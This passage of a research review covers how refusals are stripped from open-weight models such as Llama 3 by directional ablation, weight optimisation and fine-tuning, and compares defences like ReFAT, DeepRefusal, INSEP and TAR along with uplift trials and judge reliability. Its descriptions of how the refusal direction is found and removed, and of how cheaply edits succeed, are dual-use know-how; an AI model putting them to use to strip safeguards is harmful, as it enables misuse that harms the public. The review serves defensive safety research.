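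Dombrowski and colleagues call their score a proxy and warn that it may overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used to measure accuracy. Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than writing correct instructions, and instructions are only part of what an attacker needs. The score is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much harm a model could do.

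### More compliance, little more skill

*Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026), which Young cites as evidence that compliance is not the same as competence, measured the two separately. It tested three small Qwen 2.5 models on 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and ten requests for help with misuse. Erasing one refusal direction raised the average share of misuse requests that the models complied with from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised their average score on the security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

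Ablation could do little to raise the security score, since the original models refused only 17% of those tasks. Ablation reduced refusals to 11%, but so did erasing a random direction. Most of the models' failures came from lack of skill. Fine-tuning on 240 examples of security work, by contrast, raised the score to 0.87, while unsafe compliance rose only to 0.13.

The rise in unsafe compliance comes from a small sample. Of 30 answers, ten from each model, three were unsafe before the edit and 14 after it. The scoring rule counted an answer as unsafe if it did not refuse and contained procedural language, whether or not the procedure would work. Unsafe compliance and legitimate work were also scored on different tasks, so the small gain on legitimate work doesn't prove that the unsafe answers were useless. In David and Gervais's pilot test on fewer prompts, the same kind of edit lowered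 the security scores of all three Qwen models.

### How much risk the edits added

Arditi and colleagues had argued that their method added little risk because fine-tuning could already remove refusals and the base models were public. A third argument, that other models without refusals were already available, grew stronger over time. By October 2024, Lermen and colleagues had found 771 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names.

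An Instruct model with its refusals removed is more useful than a base model, especially as an agent, because it keeps the other abilities that Meta's later training added. Base models are hard to steer, and Meta trained only the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 to use tools.

One problem with justifying a release by saying that similar models are already available is that each release strengthens the argument for the next. Young used this argument when he published most of his edited models in 2026. He noted that outsiders had already made comparable versions of nine of the ten original models he used, but he did not claim that they worked equally well. He found no earlier edited version of the tenth, OLMo 2 32B. He put his own version behind a login that records who downloads the model but approves everyone automatically. Carleo and colleagues kept their edited models private.

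These arguments concern the risk added by one more method or edited model. They do not show that releasing the original weights was safe. If anyone can easily remove refusals, a developer has to assume that someone will, so the risk of a release depends on what the model can do without them. One can consistently accept that ablation added little to the risk from Llama 3 and still object to releasing a much more capable model with the same weakness.

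Arditi and colleagues similarly considered the risk from the models of 2024 relatively low, but warned that it could soon become significant as models improved and began to act with more autonomy. On this view, the same edit becomes more dangerous with each generation even if it gets no easier to perform.

There is some evidence for this in studies of uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could get elsewhere. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two trials from 2024 found no significant uplift. Later, a trial of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 found that people performed 2.53 times as well with the model as without it, and novices in a 2026 study were 4.16 times as accurate with recent models. But the paper's own trial, with 527 teams, found uplift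 below its threshold for concern overall and slightly above it for radiological weapons. None of these trials tested an edited Llama 3, and their ratios don't form a trend because the tasks and measures differed.

### Meta's position

Meta's case for releasing Llama 3.1 also rested on uplift. In a letter published with the models, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that the first question should be whether a model can facilitate more harm than information people can quickly find through a search engine. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* also reports his argument that open models should be safer against unintentional harm because more people can examine them. He expected actors with more computing power to check deliberate misuse by those with less.

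Meta had tested the claim about uplift in a trial described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Novice and expert hackers attempted one simulated challenge using the internet, then another of similar difficulty using both the internet and the 405B model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* concludes that Llama 3 did not significantly improve the success of cyberattacks compared with using the web alone. Practice on the first challenge would, if anything, have helped people on the second, which makes the lack of a clear improvement more convincing.

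Lermen and colleagues object that Meta did not try to remove the model's safeguards in its security tests. A model may give little help because it lacks the ability or because it refuses, and only a lack of ability is reassuring once the weights are public. They propose testing every model both with its safeguards, to measure refusals, and after ablation, to measure ability. Transformer's July 2024 newsletter similarly criticised Zuckerberg for promising in his letter to reduce risks before release without mentioning how easily others could undo those measures.

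Meta has since become more selective. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model for personal computers. According to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, Zuckerberg argued against treating extreme concentration of power as the only safe path and said Meta's independent directors would gain the authority to approve the safety criteria for releases.

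In October Meta released the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Meta therefore now accepts that some models may be too capable to release, although it also has commercial reasons for keeping them closed.

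## Defences tested on Llama 3, and whether later models resist

Researchers have tested several ways to make refusals harder to remove from Llama 3 and other open models. Most must be applied before the developer releases the weights, so they can't protect the copies of Llama 3 already published.

### Training without the refusal direction

Directional ablation works because a model relies heavily on one direction to refuse. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, trained models to refuse without it. Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. For a fixed share $q$ of the training, the software removes the refusal direction from the activations while the model processes the request. With a harmful request $x$ and its refusal $y$, and a harmless request $x'$ and its helpful answer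 $y'$, training minimises the average of

$$-\,q\,\log p_{\mathrm{abl}}(y \mid x)\;-\;(1-q)\,\log p(y \mid x)\;-\;\log p(y' \mid x')$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model normally gives an answer, and $p_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is the probability with the direction removed. Training can reduce the loss from $p_{\mathrm{abl}}$ only if the model learns another way of triggering a refusal. The harmless examples keep it from refusing everything. The direction shifts as the weights change, so the software recalculates it every few steps.

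When the direction was removed from Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded 53.3% of the time before this training and 10.4% after it. Ordinary refusal training on the same examples lowered the rate only to 50.8%, so nearly all of the benefit came from removing the direction during training. The defence also made jailbreak prompts less effective. Adversarial suffixes, for example, succeeded 13.3% of the time instead of 27.1%. Yu and colleagues had expected this because they had found that four kinds of jailbreak weaken the refusal signal in Llama 3, and that restoring it made most of the jailbreaks fail.

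The defence lowered Llama 3's benchmark scores slightly. Its MMLU score fell from 65.9% to 65.2%, and its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that a language model marks out of 10, fell from 7.24 to 6.98. Llama 3 answered borderline but harmless prompts as often as before.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a related defence, DeepRefusal, in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They calculate the refusal direction once and remove it at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. They also give the model the opening of a harmful answer and train it to break off and refuse. On Llama 3 8B, this cut the success rate of directional ablation from 92.5% to 0.2%. On Llama 2 7B, 36.9% of attacks still succeeded.

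The 0.2% does not show that DeepRefusal is stronger than ReFAT. One group measured 92.5% and the other 53.3% on the same undefended Llama 3 8B, so their prompts, judges or ways of removing the direction must have differed greatly.

DeepRefusal reduced general performance more. The MMLU score hardly changed, but the score on GSM8K's maths problems fell from 75.4% to 72.4% and the MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94. Ordinary refusal training on similar data lowered the MT-Bench score by about two thirds as much, so removing the direction was probably responsible for only part of that loss.

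In tests by Xie and colleagues, fewer attacks succeeded when the software removed the direction more often, but the model also refused more harmless prompts. With the probability of removal set to 0.3, 73.5% of attacks succeeded. At 0.5, 3.3% succeeded, and the model refused 28.5% of a set of harmless borderline prompts. At 1, no attacks succeeded, and the model refused 49.5% of the harmless prompts. Their main results give 0.2% rather than 3.3% for what appears to be the same setting of 0.5, so the exact figure is uncertain.

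They also tried recalculating the direction during training, as ReFAT does, but 75.8% of attacks still succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues report, even allowing for the other differences between the methods.

### Low harm scores from damaged models

An outside test of ReFAT was also less favourable. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared seven defences, including their own, on eight models under five attacks, four of which edit the weights. The only Llama was the small Llama 3.2 1B. They gave each defended model a score that combines safety with usefulness:

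$$(1-h)\times\min(c,\;d,\;1-o)\times\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{m}{m_0}\Big)$$

Here $h$ is the average harm under attack, $c$ is the share of coherent answers, $d$ is the share that address the question, and $o$ is the share of harmless prompts refused. The last factor compares the MMLU score $m$ with the undefended model's score $m_0$.

Measuring harm alone would have been misleading, because a defence can reduce harm while leaving the model too unhelpful to release. On Llama 3.2 1B, a defence called latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during safety training, reduced harm to 0.003, but the model then refused 86% of harmless test prompts. Its combined score was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the undefended model.

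ReFAT scored 0.44 on Llama 3.2 1B, slightly better than no defence, but it scored worse than no defence on five of the eight models. Brugere and colleagues mostly tested different models from those Yu and colleagues had used, and they applied the published settings without tuning them for each model. Still, the results suggest that ReFAT's success on Llama 3 8B does not reliably extend to other models.

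Their own defence, INSEP, tries to make the refusal direction hard to find. Since ablation finds the direction by comparing average activations, INSEP trains the model to reduce the separation between harmful and harmless requests along it, which for average components $\mu_H$ and $\mu_B$ and variances $\sigma_H^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ is

$$d = \frac{(\mu_H-\mu_B)^2}{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, the separation is $16/2 = 8$. If training moves the averages to 2 and 1, the separation falls to 0.5 and the two groups largely overlap. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so the information it needs to refuse must remain elsewhere in the activations.

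INSEP scored 0.83 on Llama 3.2 1B and had the highest average across the eight models. However, its designers ran the comparison, and the attackers mostly estimated the direction from prompts that overlapped with INSEP's training data. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction on the defended model, and they do not claim that INSEP would stop every attacker.

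Young cites a 2026 defence that adds a decoy signal so that an attacker's edit removes the decoy and leaves the real refusal mechanism in place. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered the success rate of one weight-editing attack from 88.7% to 18%.

### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short stock refusals concentrate refusal behaviour in one direction. They used GPT-4o to write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts, each giving a neutral overview of the topic, declining the request and explaining the ethical reason. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and two small Qwen 2.5 models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary examples. They did not test Llama 3.

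After directional ablation, Llama 2 refused 92.7% of harmful questions with the defence and 20.7% without it. The defended Qwen models refused more than 90%, compared with about 15% for the undefended ones. Before any attack, the defence lowered Llama 2's MMLU score by only about one point. Ablating the defended model lowered its score further, from 46.4% to 41.8%, and made about 11% of its answers incoherent.

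The evidence for why this works is weaker. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and argue that the defended models keep the two more distinct after ablation. In Llama 2, ablation reduced this distance by 26% without the defence and 18% with it. But the defended model started with a smaller distance and ended at 61.0, compared with 83.3 for the undefended model. The defended model still refused far more often, so distance alone cannot explain the result.

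Young cites some separate support for the idea that wording matters. Training a 1B OLMo 2 model on more varied refusal openings made removing a single direction less effective. A developer using longer refusals would also need to check that the overview before the refusal doesn't give away useful information.

### Training against later fine-tuning

Defences against ablation do not necessarily protect against fine-tuning, which Xie and colleagues and Brugere and colleagues leave out of their tests. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to defend against it with a method called TAR. During training, the software repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model as an attacker would, and measures how well the safeguard has survived. It then adjusts the original weights $\theta$ so that the same attack would do less damage:

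$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\mathrm{safe}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_2\,L_{\mathrm{keep}}(\theta)$$

The loss $L_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is high when the attack succeeds, and $L_{\mathrm{keep}}$ is high when the defended model loses its ordinary abilities. The two $\lambda$ values weight these losses. TAR is meant to find weights that stay safe after someone tries to change them, whereas ordinary safety training only makes a model safe at release.

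TAR made Llama 3 8B's refusals only modestly more resistant to fine-tuning. Across five fine-tuning attacks, average attack success was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. The MT-Bench score fell from 8.1 to 6.3, a large loss given that the model still complied with most harmful requests after an attack. Tamirisa and colleagues also found TAR less reliable against kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those used in its training.

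Defences against fine-tuning may offer even less protection against weight editing. Young cites a test on Llama 3.1 8B in which models with such defences complied 79% to 98% of the time after an edit, compared with 99% for the undefended model. A developer therefore has to test against both kinds of attack, since an attacker can choose whichever works. Young also cites work showing that small changes to an attack can overturn a claim that a safeguard is durable.

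Some defences are meant for people who want to keep the refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them by accident, as Dombrowski and colleagues found when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on safe answers. *RefusalGuard* describes a form of ReFT with an added penalty for changing activations within the part of the space involved in refusal. If $h$ is an activation, $\tilde h$ is its edited version and $P$ is the projection onto that part of the space, the penalty is the average of

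$$\lVert P(\tilde h - h)\rVert^2$$

The penalty applies to only part of the activation, so training can still change the rest freely. The researchers report attack success close to that of the original models and competitive performance on the new tasks. But whoever fine-tunes the model has to apply the penalty, and someone trying to remove refusals would leave it out.

*RefusalGuard* also reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples weakened the activations' alignment with the original refusal directions as attack success rose. Zhao and colleagues had found that a model's internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed after harmful fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, because fine-tuning could then weaken the refusal signal while the model still recognises harmful requests.

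### Removing or withholding dangerous knowledge

Developers could filter dangerous material out of the training text. A model that has never learned how to make a weapon cannot explain it, even if its refusal behaviour is removed. The filtering has to happen before the main training, so testing this defence on Llama 3 would mean training a new model from scratch.

In the closest experiment on Llama 3, Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to suppress expert knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in the already trained 8B model, then tried to restore it with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning. They compared TAR with RMU, an earlier method that disrupts the model's internal representations of a subject. The scores below are percentages on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%.

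| Subject | Original | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | General knowledge, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 / 64.9 | 28.1 / 35.2 | 67.3 / 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 / 46.0 | 28.4 / 27.1 | 68.2 / 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 / 42.2 | 23.6 / 28.6 | 68.2 / 60.7 |

Fine-tuning restored most of the accuracy that RMU had removed, so the knowledge had probably been there all along. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, but its low scores do not prove that the knowledge is gone, because a different attack might still recover it. TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points, far more than the defences based on the refusal direction lowered MMLU scores.

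Filtering information out of the training data leaves no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover, at least for facts the model cannot work out from other material. The attacker would have to supply the missing information by fine-tuning or in the prompt. But filtering may also remove material that biologists and security researchers need, and a model with web access can look up what was filtered out.

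Safety measures built into the main training may also make refusals harder to remove. Young cites a study of a 1.7B model in which the version trained with the full set of these measures was the most robust to abliteration. That result concerns whether refusals survive, so it doesn't show how much filtering reduces dangerous knowledge.

### Are newer models harder to edit?

If safety training has improved, newer models might resist editing better even without a special defence. Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, says removing a direction works well on older models but often fails on the latest ones. In November 2026, Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer models from four families. None were Llama models, so the results don't show whether later Llama models resist editing better than Llama 3.

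Young edited each model with several methods that remove refusal directions and one that, instead of looking for a direction, searches for weight changes that make the model process harmful requests more like harmless ones. Each search had the same nominal budget and the same limit on how much the edit could change the model's first-word predictions on harmless prompts. An automatic judge, WildGuard, then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts that the searches had not used.

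The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more often.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based removal | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
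| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's claim best. Before modification, the two models refused about equally often, but direction-based removal left far more refusals in the newer one. The optimisation-based method worked about equally well on both OLMo models, but in the larger Qwen pair it left many more refusals in the newer model.

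Before editing, the newer Mistral model refused 17.9 points more than its predecessor, but this lead disappeared after either kind of edit. In the smaller Qwen pair, the gap after direction-based removal was almost the same as the original gap, so it may reflect a higher starting refusal rate rather than greater resistance.

The choice of prompts could even reverse the answer. Young took 772 prompts from public test sets and 200 from a collection of malicious-code requests that he had helped compile. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma refused 49.3 points more than the older one on the code requests but 6.8 points less on the public prompts. The average over all the prompts was

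$$\frac{200 \times 49.3 + 772 \times (-6.8)}{972} \approx +4.7$$

Someone using only the public prompts would have concluded that the newer Gemma was easier to edit. One direction-based edit also failed on Gemma 4, leaving it with about as many refusals as the original model. Without that edit, the average would have been −1.1.

The results may also reflect chance, because Young ran each search on the larger models only once. When he repeated the searches on the smaller Qwen pair from a different random starting point, refusal rates typically changed by 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2, and the newer model's 14.2-point lead after optimisation-based removal disappeared. Young used these repeats to estimate the noise in the larger pairs, and only the OLMo increase after direction-based removal exceeded the noise under both estimates. The optimisation-based results for the larger pairs are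 therefore tentative.

Even the OLMo result may have causes other than better safety training, since the models in each pair also differ in size, architecture and training data. In the Gemma and OLMo models, a processing step after each layer's output matrices can weaken a directional edit. When Young corrected one method for this, refusals fell in all four models, but the newer OLMo still refused much more than the older one. The correction also lowered Gemma 4's average benchmark score by 21.4 points.

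A larger or better search might also remove more refusals. After Young's most thorough edit, Olmo 3.1 still refused 10.8% of the prompts. A version that someone else published refused 0.7%, and its average benchmark score was within a point of the original model's. For Qwen 3.8, the corresponding refusal rates were 14.0% and 1.4%. The refusals that remained after Young's edits are therefore poor evidence that these models would resist a determined attacker.

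### Judges and phrase matching on edited models

These comparisons also depend on the judge. Over the first 100 tokens of each answer, phrase matching gave an average refusal rate only 0.5 points above WildGuard's across 42 edited models, although Young had expected it to miss many refusals. But for individual models the two rates differed by an average of 7 points, in either direction.

When phrase matching was applied to the full answers, it gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's. Edited models often comply and then add a warning or disclaimer, which can contain the same phrases as a refusal. Searching only a short sample of each answer would have avoided counting these later warnings as refusals.

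Young measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each judge labels half of the answers as refusals, chance agreement is 50%, and judges who agree on 70% of answers have a kappa of 0.4. In the four larger pairs, the kappa between phrase matching and WildGuard on full answers was 0.73 for the original models and 0.40 for the edited ones.

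WildGuard and a second language-model judge agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.82 on the edited models, but this does not prove either right because both could make the same mistakes. Young cites an earlier comparison with human labels in which phrase matching had a kappa of 0.37 and WildGuard 0.61. Neither Young nor anyone before had checked WildGuard against human judgements of edited models' answers. WildGuard and OLMo also come from the same developer, and both the newer and older OLMo models were trained on some of WildGuard's prompts. The second judge still found a 32.3-point increase for the OLMo pair after direction-based removal, so that result does not depend on WildGuard alone.

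HarmBench's classifier labelled as harmful 75.1% of the edited larger models' answers that WildGuard did not count as refusals. The other non-refusals may have been safe, incomplete or useless.

An error of several points could easily change the ranking of two edits or two defences with similar scores, but it would not change the main result for Llama 3 8B, where ablation removed nearly all refusals.

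### What would count as progress

One goal is to make removal require more computing resources. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest a natural limit, since an attacker who needs a large part of the resources used for the original training could train a model without safeguards instead. Removal currently takes far less. In Young's study, a search on one of the larger models took a median of 18 minutes with a direction-based method and 81 minutes with the optimisation-based one, on a single processor.

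Making Volkov's fine-tuning of Llama 3 70B a hundred times more expensive would raise its cost only from $2.50 to $250. The higher cost would also have to deter everyone who might share the result, since one uploaded copy is enough for everyone else. Sharing is less useful for getting around a defence that damages the edited model, since everyone who downloads the model gets the same damage. The loss of coherence in Abu Shairah and colleagues' defended Llama 2 is a small example of such damage.

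The other goal is to reduce the harm a model can do after its refusals are gone. Dombrowski and colleagues' measure, which multiplies accuracy by compliance, can show whether a defence achieves this. TAR reduced accuracy on dangerous biology from 70.5% to 35.2%. In an edited model that complies with 98% of requests, the same reduction would lower the score from 0.69 to 0.34, not far above the level of guessing. The model would comply just as often, but would have lost most of its measurable knowledge of the subject.

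Young cites a different approach, in which the developer accepts that attackers will remove the refusals and trains the model to give false answers to most hazardous requests. This defence would fail a test that counted only refusals, but it could still hinder someone seeking reliable instructions. The false instructions may also be dangerous.

Harassment, sexual role-play involving children and encouragement of violence require no expert information, so limiting what a model knows would do little to prevent them. A defence against these uses would have to keep the model from complying. For weapons and cyberattacks, a model that complies but lacks the necessary knowledge could be safer than one that has the knowledge but refuses until someone edits it.
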